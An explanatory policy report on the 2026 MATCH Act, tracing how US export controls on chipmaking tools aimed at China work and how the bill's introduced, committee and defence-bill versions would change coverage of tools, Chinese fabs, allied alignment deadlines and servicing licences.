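# The MATCH Act and the Move to Write Chipmaking-Tool Export Controls into Law

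## How the United States controls chipmaking tools, and who decides

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill that Republicans and Democrats introduced in both houses of the US Congress on 2 April 2026. It would write into law US export controls on chipmaking tools (the machines, parts and software used to make semiconductors). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) currently sets these controls by regulation and can tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress.

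China is the main target of the controls. In its last large rule on tools, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that China could use advanced chips made at home for military AI, weapons design and mass surveillance. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the case for controlling the tools as well as the chips. A ban on selling chips limits what China has today, but chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a ban on tools limits what China can produce for years afterwards.

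### How factories make chips, and with whose machines

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a thin disc of silicon called a wafer and builds circuits on it layer by layer. Each layer takes roughly the same cycle of steps. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of material, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist from a master plate called a photomask, and a developer washes part of the resist away. An etching tool then removes the film where the resist is gone. Inspection tools measure the result and look for flaws. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these cycles before the fab cuts up the wafer and packages the chips.

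Five companies dominate the trade in chipmaking tools. ASML, of the Netherlands, makes lithography machines. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research make deposition and etching equipment, among other tools. KLA, also American, specialises in measurement and inspection. China is a very large customer for all five. A congressional investigation, reported in *US Lawmakers Urge Broader Chipmaking Equipment Ban for China* (Mahasenan, 2025), found that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in 2024, mainly from these suppliers. That was 66% more than in 2022 and nearly 39% of the five suppliers' total sales.

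Lithography sets the limit on how fine a circuit can be. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print in a single exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and puts a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. The limit is then about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres. (Trade names such as "7nm" label a generation of manufacturing and do not measure any one feature.)

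A fab without EUV can still get below the 36-nanometre limit by splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them separately, with extra deposition and etching in between. This multi-patterning costs more, takes longer and leaves more room for error. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses immersion scanners from ASML and Japan's Nikon in its 7nm lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the US and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since the first Trump administration. The argument in Washington is now largely about how much of the older technology, immersion DUV, China may still buy and keep running.

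### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), the President "shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction. The Secretary of Commerce carries out most of these duties for the President, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Secretary keeps one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, requires licences, and creates exceptions to them. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements these controls through the Export Administration Regulations.

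Suppose an American company wants to ship an etching tool to a fab in Shanghai. It looks up the tool on the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes items by technical parameters and gives each group a code. The code and the destination may be enough to require a licence. If the requirement applies to every buyer in a country, apart from stated exceptions, it is a countrywide control. Other requirements depend on what the buyer does. A tool that can go to a fab making simple chips without a licence may need one if the company knows that the fab makes "advanced-node" chips, which include logic chips of the 16/14nm generation and below and flash memory with 128 layers or more.

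An export that requires a licence may still be allowed, depending on the licensing policy BIS has set for that kind of export. Officials may weigh applications case by case, start from a presumption of denial, or follow a policy of denial, which is an instruction to refuse. BIS made clear in October 2023 that it can still consider and approve individual applications under a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS can also waive the licence requirement. In December 2024 it created an exception that lets suppliers ship less advanced equipment to certain restricted fabs that do not currently make advanced chips, provided the suppliers notify BIS 45 days ahead and report on how the buyer uses the tools. One fab qualified when the exception was created.

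Companies that break the rules face civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. BIS added Huawei in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the memory maker YMTC in 2022. Each entry has its own licence requirement and licensing policy, which can be lenient. For SMIC, the restrictions applied below the 10nm generation, while technology for 14nm and above needed no licence. Between November 2020 and April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC. Because the list applies to named organisations, companies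 can also reorganise to get around it. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS never listed the new company, which resumed licensing technology from American and other foreign firms.

Export controls would be of limited use if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. The Congressional Research Service puts direct US exports of chipmaking tools to China at $4.2 billion in 2024, excluding sales through third countries. Tom's Hardware reported that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had a combined $19 billion of revenue in China in 2025. The years differ, and revenue includes more than machines, but the gap suggests that even American firms supply China largely from other countries. Two legal rules extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad.

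Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under US controls when controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value, which is 25% for most goods going to China. A $10 million machine with $2 million of controlled American parts would fall below that threshold. BIS can set the threshold at zero for particular products, and in December 2024 it did so for specified chipmaking tools bound for China that contain even one US-origin chip.

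The other rule, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product was made and can apply even when the product contains nothing American. Under the December 2024 version, a foreign-made tool on the relevant list comes under US control if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, if it was made in a plant whose main equipment is such a product, or if it contains a component from such a plant. For the component test, BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip factories that any chip can be presumed to have been made with at least one. It therefore told exporters to treat a single chip in a foreign-made tool as a warning sign that the rule applies. Since modern chipmaking tools all contain chips, BIS has in effect asserted authority over nearly every tool in the listed categories, wherever its maker is based.

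It then chose not to use most of that authority against close partners. The December 2024 rule generally exempts tools shipped from a list of countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, that belong to the multilateral export control regimes and can control the equipment themselves.

### The tool controls from 2018 to 2024

The first major restriction came through diplomacy. In 2018 the Trump administration began working with the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has not been able to ship one there. Over the next two years the administration relied mainly on the Entity List. In 2020 it also widened the foreign direct product rule so that US controls covered any firm making chips for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment.

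The Biden administration changed the approach with a rule issued on 7 October 2022. The rule added certain chipmaking tools to the Commerce Control List, along with advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It restricted sales according to what a Chinese fab made, whether or not the fab's owner was on the Entity List. It also required "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China. This requirement stopped American toolmakers from servicing machines they had already sold to advanced fabs.

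BIS issued a second round of controls in October 2023, adding more types of tool and requiring licences to ship them to Macau and to every country under a US arms embargo, including China. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan also reached an understanding that year on aligning their tool controls, and the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their own rules in 2023 and 2024.

The largest round of controls came in December 2024, in the Biden administration's last weeks. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, counts 24 types of tool and three types of software under new controls, and 140 additions to the Entity List. Sixteen organisations, nine newly listed and seven already on the list, received a designation that brings foreign-made tools for them under US jurisdiction. BIS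 said Chinese buyers had kept buying tools made outside the United States with American technology, and it wrote the new foreign direct product rules to stop this.

Other parts of the package addressed specific workarounds. The old definition of an advanced memory chip depended on line spacing, so manufacturers could raise memory density without meeting the definition by making cells more compact or stacking them. BIS replaced that definition with tests of cell area and density. It also restricted components destined for Chinese companies that build their own chipmaking tools, and warned suppliers about requests to service machines that a third party had upgraded for more advanced work or whose export history was doubtful.

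BIS acknowledged that the controls are more complex than broader ones would be, because it designed them to restrict advanced production without much disturbing ordinary commerce. Such rules also take time to write. The Congressional Research Service notes that the long preparation can signal what is coming, so Chinese firms may be able to stockpile tools before a control takes effect.

### What Dutch and Japanese firms may still do

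Because of the exemption for partner countries, what ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell from home is mostly determined by Dutch and Japanese law, which is looser than the American rules. The congressional investigation that Mahasenan reported found that mismatches between the three countries' rules let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. The clearest case is lithography, where CNAS observed in April 2026 that allied firms can still sell Chinese buyers older machines that can produce AI chips.

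The wider gap is in servicing: installation, repair, calibration, software updates and technical help for tools already delivered. Fabs run their machines around the clock, and the machines need constant attention. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate tools and swap parts. On a DUV machine, that work includes replacing the light-source laser when it wears out. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not do such work in China's advanced fabs, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors may, even on machines they can no longer sell there.

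The difference comes from how BIS wrote the rules. The restriction on supporting advanced fabs applies to US persons, so it does not cover a Dutch engineer employed by a Dutch company. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 apply to goods, and an engineer who recalibrates a lawfully delivered scanner may not be supplying any.

American toolmakers therefore lose business to foreign rivals while the Chinese fabs keep running, and members of both parties have complained about this. In February 2026 a group of lawmakers, including Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce about the problem. They asked for restrictions on servicing and a strategy to win allied support for countrywide controls on critical tools (Business Standard, 2026).

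### Who can change the rules

BIS can change nearly everything described so far by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. This includes the control list, the licensing policies, the exceptions, the de minimis threshold and the foreign direct product rule. Most federal agencies must first publish a proposal and take public comments, and anyone harmed by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from these parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. It still requires advance notice to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, with an explanation of the change, but gives them no power to stop it. BIS often invites comments anyway, but only after issuing the rule. Its December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register.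 BIS first set a comment deadline of 31 January 2025 and later extended it to 14 March.

Changes to the Entity List involve a little more procedure. A committee of officials from several departments votes on additions and removals, and removals must be unanimous. But that committee also exists by regulation.

Commerce makes some decisions with almost no public record. It can send a single company a letter that immediately requires it to get a licence, and can withdraw the letter just as easily, as it did with chip-design software in the summer of 2025. The law keeps decisions on individual licences confidential unless the Secretary finds that disclosure serves the national interest, but the chairman or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can obtain them.

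The Commerce Department does not always write the rules itself. The Act gives the basic authority to the President, and the White House can choose who exercises it. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on AI data centres. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

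That rule was the most important change to chip controls in almost two years, but it did not change the controls on chipmaking tools. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, licences for AI chips going to five more countries, and the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the same changes and none to chipmaking tools. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had amended and clarified the December 2024 package in a rule mainly about chip foundries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). ChinaTalk found no substantive update to the tool controls between December 2024 and June 2026. On the public record, then, the tool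 rules in force are still essentially those of December 2024, though letters to individual companies would not appear there.

On 30 September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would have affected many tool buyers and closed the kind of gap that had let Honor avoid restrictions. In November it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, again without prior notice or comment. The Trump administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

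Administrations can do this because Congress, which has the constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce, has delegated its power over exports to the executive branch in broad terms, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* describes. The 2018 Act gives extensive guidance on the purposes of controls, including that they should be flexible enough to meet new threats, but little on particular goods or countries.

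Congress wrote firmer limits into the Act for countries that support international terrorism. The Act requires a licence for goods that could contribute significantly to these countries' military potential or their ability to support terrorism, and the administration must notify Congress 30 days before issuing one. The government cannot take a country off the terrorism list until the President has certified in a report to Congress that the country has changed its conduct. The Act contains no comparable limits for chipmaking tools. To lift the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024, an administration would need to notify two committees and publish a new rule.

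## What the MATCH Act would require, and how its text has changed

The MATCH Act would take part of this choice away from the administration. It lists the minimum set of tools and Chinese factories that US controls must cover, sets deadlines for officials, and prescribes what happens if allied governments do not adopt matching controls. The Export Control Reform Act would stay in force, and BIS would still write regulations and process licence applications, but it would have to meet requirements that only Congress could change.

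Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced H.R. 8170, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The Senate has a companion bill, S. 4281. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bills, summarises them as a single measure with a 150-day deadline for allies. After a revised draft of 16 April, Baumgartner offered a complete replacement for the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which became the basis of the committee text. In June he proposed a similar version for the defence bill, and in December congressional negotiators reached a compromise that so far only press reports describe.

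### The timetable in the introduced bill

The bill's deadlines run from the day it becomes law. It gives most duties jointly to the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS and the secretary of state. They must coordinate with the secretaries of energy and defense. Summaries of the bill often leave out the State Department. FDD Action, for instance, describes BIS as the agency that would extend US jurisdiction. Under the bill as introduced, State would share responsibility for regulations that BIS now issues after consulting State.

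By day 60, the officials must identify all covered tools and covered facilities, as the bill defines them, and send the list to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees. They must repeat the review every year.

American diplomats would have to begin talks immediately with each "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes covered tools or components and is not itself a target of the bill. The Netherlands and Japan are the obvious cases, but a country that makes only an important component would also qualify. The diplomats would have to ask each country for countrywide controls on covered tools and for licence requirements, with a policy of denial, on anything sent to a covered facility and any servicing there. By day 90, officials would have to brief Congress on which allies have agreed, what incentives might persuade the others, and what the United States plans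 to do itself.

The officials must do two things by day 150. First, they must publish regulations that bring all US-origin covered tools under countrywide controls and place covered facilities in the target countries under "comprehensive U.S. restrictions", a phrase the bill does not define. This requirement applies whether or not the allies act. Second, they must either certify to Congress that all allied supplier countries have put the requested controls in place or send Congress a list of those that have not. An ally may use different legal means if they have "the same practical effect".

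A single holdout is enough to prevent the certification. The officials must then issue further regulations, which would:

- apply countrywide controls to covered tools and components exported from the countries on the list;
- require a licence for all servicing at covered facilities, with a policy of denial;
- prohibit exports from the listed countries to covered facilities of anything that US rules can reach.

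To control the tools, the officials may claim jurisdiction over the finished machine or restrict the American components that go into it. BIS could forbid American suppliers to provide essential parts for scanners bound for China, without having to forbid a Dutch company to ship the scanners.

If the secretaries of defense and energy agree, the officials can postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, which would give allies at most 240 days in total. To do so they must certify that the delay serves national security despite the risk that Chinese buyers will use it to stockpile tools, and that at least one allied government is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls. They must also report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

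Starting on day 180, the officials must send Congress an annual report that lists the tools and facilities, compares US and allied controls, and certifies that the required licensing rules are in place. If an ally later adopts the controls, the officials may lift the American controls on goods from that country after notifying the two committees. If they then determine that the ally has "materially weakened" its rules, they must reimpose the American controls within 60 days.

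The whole Act expires five years after it becomes law, although legal proceedings and obligations that began earlier continue. After that, BIS could keep the same controls under the Export Control Reform Act or drop them, since the decision would again belong to the executive.

### Which tools the bill covers

The definition of a covered tool has a general test and a minimum list. The general test applies to any chipmaking machine or component that meets two conditions:

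1. It is, or can be made, subject to the Export Administration Regulations.
2. The officials determine that, as of the date of enactment, no target country produces it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product.

A foreign tool comes off the list only if its Chinese equivalent meets both halves of the second condition, so neither a good prototype nor an inferior mass-produced machine would be enough.

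Almost any modern tool would meet the bill's condition on jurisdiction, because the bill sets the de minimis threshold at zero and adopts BIS's December 2024 presumption about chips. Unlike the BIS rule, the bill would not exempt tools from the Netherlands or Japan if those countries failed to align.

Whatever the officials conclude under the general test, the introduced bill also has a minimum list. It includes every chipmaking tool, material and software product that already requires a licence for export to any destination in a target country. It then adds four kinds of equipment by name:

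- all immersion DUV lithography machines;
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link stacked chips;
- cryogenic etching equipment, which works at very low temperatures and is useful for cutting the deep, narrow holes in flash memory;
- equipment for depositing cobalt, a metal used in very fine wiring.

The bill covers these tools "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a lithography machine aligns one layer of a chip with the layer below. Existing rules use it to separate more capable scanners from less capable ones, which manufacturers can sell. The introduced bill would remove that distinction for immersion machines.

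Last, the list presumptively includes everything in three groups on the Commerce Control List, 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, which cover a broad range of manufacturing and inspection equipment. The officials may remove an item in these groups from the list by determining that it does not belong there.

Under a countrywide control, companies would need a licence to export these tools to a target country or service them anywhere in it, and the US government would have a policy of denying applications. The target countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state could add others that are under a US arms embargo. Factories that exist when the bill becomes law would be exempt as long as the company that owns and operates them and its ultimate parent are both based outside the target countries. The exemption would cover plants that South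 Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers already run in China, but not new plants or existing ones sold to a Chinese owner.

### Which factories the bill covers

The tool controls restrict selected machines for every Chinese-owned fab, while the facility controls restrict nearly every product, including ordinary parts and supplies, for selected fabs.

A factory qualifies as a covered facility if it is in a target country and produces advanced-node chips, again with the exception for existing foreign-owned plants.

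It can also qualify because of its connections. The introduced bill covers any facility that certain companies own or control, that has ever been under their ownership or control, that shares an owner with them, or that manufactures at their direction. The companies are:

- those described in section 5949(j)(3)(A) and (B) of the defence law for fiscal 2023, which are SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC;
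- Huawei and Hua Hong, a large contract chipmaker that mostly uses older processes;
- every maker or developer of chipmaking tools with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a target country;
- subsidiaries, affiliates and successors of all of these, and companies that have a joint venture, joint research agreement, technology transfer agreement or similar arrangement with them.

Section 5949, a procurement rule, bars federal agencies from buying certain products that contain chips from the three companies. The MATCH Act reuses that list for export controls and adds Huawei and Hua Hong. Together these are the five Chinese chip firms that Tom's Hardware described as restricted by statute. The bill's opening statement of Congress's views, which is not binding, names ten more companies, all in the equipment business, including NAURA, AMEC and the lithography firm SMEE. The controls cover these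 toolmakers through the general clause on equipment producers.

The second route covers factories based on their connections, so it includes those that make no advanced chips. A SMIC line producing simple power-management chips would face the same restrictions as SMIC's 7nm lines. The words "ever has been" appear intended to cover cases like Huawei's sale of Honor.

The partner clause goes much further, perhaps further than its drafters meant, because it does not require the facility to be in China and the exception for foreign-owned plants does not apply to it. Under a literal reading, a joint research agreement with NAURA would make a European chipmaker's own factories in Europe covered facilities. If the Netherlands failed to align, the bill would direct US officials to prohibit Dutch exports to those factories. Officials could hardly have enforced such a rule, and the committee removed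 the clause.

### What officials must do, and what they may decide

The bill as introduced uses "shall" for almost every step, but many of these duties begin only after officials make a judgement, or leave officials to decide what the duty requires. The table lists each duty with the judgements it involves.

| What officials "shall" do | What is left for them to determine |
|---|---|
| List covered tools and facilities by day 60 and every year after | Whether China makes a comparable tool in high volume; which tools to strike from the presumptive part of the list; which factories make advanced-node chips |
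| Start talks with allies at once and brief Congress by day 90 | What incentives to offer |
| Publish rules on US-origin tools and covered facilities by day 150 | What counts as "comprehensive" restrictions |
| Certify by day 150 that all allies have aligned, or list those that have not | Whether an ally's different rules have "the same practical effect" |
| Extend US controls if they cannot certify alignment | Whether to control the foreign machine, its American components or both |
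| Refuse licences for servicing at covered facilities if they cannot certify alignment | Nothing, once a factory is a covered facility |
| Reimpose a lifted control within 60 days | Whether to lift it in the first place; whether the ally has "materially weakened" its own rules |

Two further powers are wholly optional: the 90-day waiver and the addition of more target countries.

The bill is firmest where it requires no finding of fact. An immersion scanner is a covered tool, and a SMIC factory is a covered facility, whatever an administration thinks of the evidence. Of the bill's important parts, the judgement about "the same practical effect" is the most open to interpretation. Suppose the Dutch government controlled immersion scanners but reviewed each application on its merits, and had refused every one so far. The text gives no test for deciding whether this is equivalent to a policy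 of denial, so an administration could certify that it was if it wanted to avoid a dispute with The Hague, or find that it was not if it wanted to press the Dutch.

The introduced bill uses the definition of advanced-node chips in BIS's regulations but does not tie it to the version in force on a particular date. BIS could therefore narrow the definition later, so that fewer factories would be covered because of what they make. This would not affect the companies the bill covers by name.

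The bill applies the same exemptions from public comment and judicial review that the Export Control Reform Act already gives BIS. The exemption from judicial review may limit how far anyone could enforce the bill's duties.

### What changed in the committee text

The committee text renames covered tools "key chokepoint semiconductor manufacturing equipment" and covered facilities "key semiconductor manufacturing facilities", but the two central categories serve the same functions. The provisions described here come from Baumgartner's substitute of 20 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that members adopted another Baumgartner amendment by voice vote, so the text they approved differs from the substitute in at least one respect.

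The substitute gives allies more time, moving the first review from day 60 to day 90 and the deadline for alignment from day 150 to day 240. The waiver shrinks to 60 days, but the longest possible wait still rises from 240 days to 300. In the introduced bill, the waiver could postpone everything due on day 150, whereas in the substitute it postpones only the decision about the allies. The regulations on American tools would therefore still fall due on day 240, even if the waiver gave foreign competitors another two months. A new clause forbids the secretary of commerce from using the waiver in a way that harms American companies' technology leadership relative to companies from allied countries, which may make the waiver hard to use at all.

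The substitute softens the licensing standard. For exports, it replaces the policy of denial with a "presumption of denial", which leaves officials free to approve an exceptional application. For servicing, it requires a licence but does not direct officials to refuse one. This was already the case in April, but some later coverage missed it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), published in October, still described a bill that would bar ASML from servicing machines in China.

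Even so, the servicing provision is ambiguous. The annual report to Congress must certify that exports to covered facilities face a presumption of denial and that applications for servicing licences "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that American and allied officials should apply one standard to each other's companies, or that servicing applications face the same presumption of denial as exports, which would restore much of what the operative clause took out.

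The list of factories becomes much shorter. Huawei and Hua Hong disappear by name, as do the clauses on past ownership, manufacturing at another company's direction, and research partners. Three groups remain:

- factories in target countries that make advanced-node chips, with the same exception for existing foreign-owned plants;
- facilities of the companies in section 5949, if US end-user or end-use controls restricted the company on 1 January 2026;
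- facilities of Chinese toolmakers and of toolmakers from the other target countries.

A facility owned by Huawei or Hua Hong could still be covered, but only if it made advanced chips or chipmaking tools. Little changes for the toolmakers, whose factories remain subject to controls on nearly every foreign part within US jurisdiction.

The substitute narrows the list of tools in some places and widens it in others. It no longer names through-silicon-via, cryogenic etching or cobalt tools, so it covers them only if they fit another part of the definition. It also drops most of group 3B993. It covers immersion scanners through control-list entries instead of naming them. It includes all of 3B001 and the lithography entry in 3B993, but removes one technical parameter from that entry. The parameter is apparently the one for overlay, and if so, the bill still covers the less precise immersion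 scanners.

Several other changes make the bill stricter. Officials may no longer remove items in groups 3B001 and 3B002 from the minimum list, whereas the introduced version set only a presumption against removing them. The substitute fixes the definition of advanced-node chips as it stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not narrow the bill's scope by amending its own regulations. Tools that an ally already restricts countrywide under a presumption of denial are automatically added to the list. Before lifting controls on an ally's goods, officials must give Congress their evidence and explain how they will monitor that ally. The controls can return if the ally keeps its rules in place but grants licences freely.

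The House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary presents the review of "chokepoint" tools and Chinese facilities as central to the bill. Officials must consider specific components, including DUV light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place during processing. If they omit a listed item, they must explain why and certify that the government has no information showing that the item qualifies. Companies and the public may submit information confidentially.

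The substitute also mentions General Prohibition 10, which suggests how BIS might regulate foreign engineers who service chipmaking tools. This existing rule prohibits dealing with or servicing a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred. It could apply to a Dutch engineer who maintains a diverted machine. It is less useful for a scanner that ASML delivered lawfully, so BIS would probably need a new rule for most of the servicing that the bill's sponsors want to control.

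The revised deadlines are not fully consistent. The first annual report, which must certify that licensing controls are in place, is still due on day 180, but the regulations that would create some of those controls are not due until day 240.

The most consequential addition is a single sentence headed "Rules of construction". It provides that nothing in the bill directs officials to enact unilateral controls where any allied supplier country's controls lack the same practical effect as the American ones. Its likely purpose is to protect American toolmakers from another gap like the one in servicing. On that reading, whenever officials tighten the rules for Applied Materials or Lam Research, they must make sure the same limits apply to ASML and Tokyo Electron.

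Unlike the introduced text, the new wording can also be read in a way that would undo much of the bill. The bill calls for extending US jurisdiction over an unwilling ally's companies only when that ally's controls fall short, and doing so is a unilateral act. Under the new sentence, nothing in the bill directs officials to act unilaterally in those circumstances. An administration that preferred to do nothing could cite that sentence against extending controls, and perhaps against the new regulations on American tools as well. The clause on extending controls still uses "shall", so the sponsors have a good argument that Congress would not have written a duty and cancelled it two pages later.

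### The defence bill amendment

Baumgartner's June proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have added the MATCH Act to the House defence bill. It indicates what the sponsor was then willing to accept, not what the House passed. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House approved its defence bill in July after considering amendments, but does not mention the MATCH Act.

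The proposal keeps the main structure of the committee text, including the 240-day deadline and the licence requirement for servicing. In the review, officials would now consult allies and compare Chinese tools with those that American and allied companies sell, instead of with the global market leader's product. The minimum list becomes narrower again, because it no longer automatically includes tools that already require a licence. It keeps only the control-list entries, including the one for less precise scanners.

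The secretary of commerce could grant the 60-day waiver in coordination with State, Defense and Energy, but would no longer need their formal concurrence. Officials could submit their certifications and annual reports to Congress in confidence, and the committees could not release them. Allied governments might find it easier to cooperate privately, but the secrecy would make it harder for anyone outside the two committees to check a doubtful finding that an ally's rules have "the same practical effect".

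Earlier versions required allies to license "all applicable items" before the United States could certify alignment, but did not state the destination. The June text corrects this by specifying exports to covered facilities.

| Provision | Introduced bill, 2 April | Committee substitute, 20 April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90, consulting allies |
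| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 240 | Day 240 |
| Waiver | One, up to 90 days | One, up to 60 days | One, up to 60 days |
| Exports of covered tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence requirement | Licence requirement |
| Immersion scanners | Named | Covered through control-list entries | Covered through control-list entries |
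| Cryogenic etching tools | Named | Not named | Not named |
| SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | Covered through section 5949 | Covered if already restricted | Covered if already restricted |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Research and joint-venture partners | Covered | Dropped | Dropped |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
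| Clause on unilateral controls | None | Added | Kept |
| Sunset | Five years | Five years | Five years |

### The December compromise

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to put the MATCH Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill. According to this account, the compromise would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align. Companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. An earlier version would have banned this servicing.

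The servicing provision is a concession compared with the introduced bill, but not compared with the committee text, because the House committee had already moved to a licence requirement in April. How much it concedes depends on the accompanying instruction for reviewing licence applications. Most servicing could stop under a presumption of denial or continue under case-by-case review.

The 150-day figure suggests the opposite. If it is right, negotiators restored the original deadline, which is 90 days shorter than the one in the committee text. But press reports have used the same figure since April, so Faisal may have carried over a description of the original bill. Whether the sunset remains is equally unclear, because all three House texts contain it but the December report does not mention it.

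### Two orders under each version

Suppose Hua Hong orders a new immersion scanner from ASML for an older production line that makes no advanced-node chips. Under present rules, the Dutch government largely decides whether to allow the sale, because BIS exempts partner countries and the line makes no advanced chips. ASML could probably deliver one of its less advanced immersion models, with a Dutch licence if the model needs one, unless BIS had intervened by letter.

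The introduced bill would block the order on two grounds. Every immersion scanner is a covered tool, whatever the age of the production line, and all of Hua Hong's factories are covered facilities because the bill names the company. If the Dutch government does not adopt a policy of denial within 150 days, US officials must extend their own. Rushing the delivery might not help, because the bill counts installation as servicing, and a scanner that reached Shanghai on day 140 might not be installed before the ban on servicing took effect.

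Under the committee text and the June amendment, the older line is no longer a covered facility. The scanner remains a covered tool, so the order would face a presumption of denial, though officials could approve it in an unusual case. The change makes a larger difference for the line's other equipment. Hua Hong could keep buying deposition or cleaning equipment not on the list of covered tools, whereas the introduced bill would have cut off nearly all of it. The December compromise would probably give the same result for the scanner if its list of tools still includes the less precise immersion models.

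Suppose a scanner already at SMIC needs a new light-source laser. ASML's Dutch engineers are currently allowed to install it, even in an advanced SMIC fab, and ASML may be able to supply it from outside the United States. A shipment from an American plant, however, can already require a US licence because SMIC is on the Entity List.

The introduced bill would block both the supply of the laser and its installation. SMIC's factories are covered facilities through section 5949, regardless of how advanced their technology is. The laser falls within US reach if it contains any controlled American content or a single chip presumed to have been made with American tools, and installing it counts as servicing. Both would face a policy of denial, under Dutch law if the Netherlands aligns its controls with those of the US and under American law if it does not.

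The committee text treats installing a replacement laser differently from supplying it. The engineer needs a licence for the installation, and officials have no clear instruction to refuse it. The laser itself is still an export to a covered facility. It faces a presumption of denial if the Dutch have aligned their controls with US ones; otherwise, the bill requires the secretary of commerce to impose controls "prohibiting" such exports. The definition of servicing includes repair, installation and software updates but does not mention the supply of parts. ASML might therefore get permission to install a replacement laser but not to ship it.

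BIS could avoid that result by treating parts for an approved repair as part of the service, or by licensing them under the exceptions that a presumption of denial allows. The June amendment does not solve this problem. The reported compromise lets ASML apply to send the engineer, but how much this helps SMIC will depend largely on how the final text treats spare parts.

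## The bill's path through Congress and the other chip export bills of 2026

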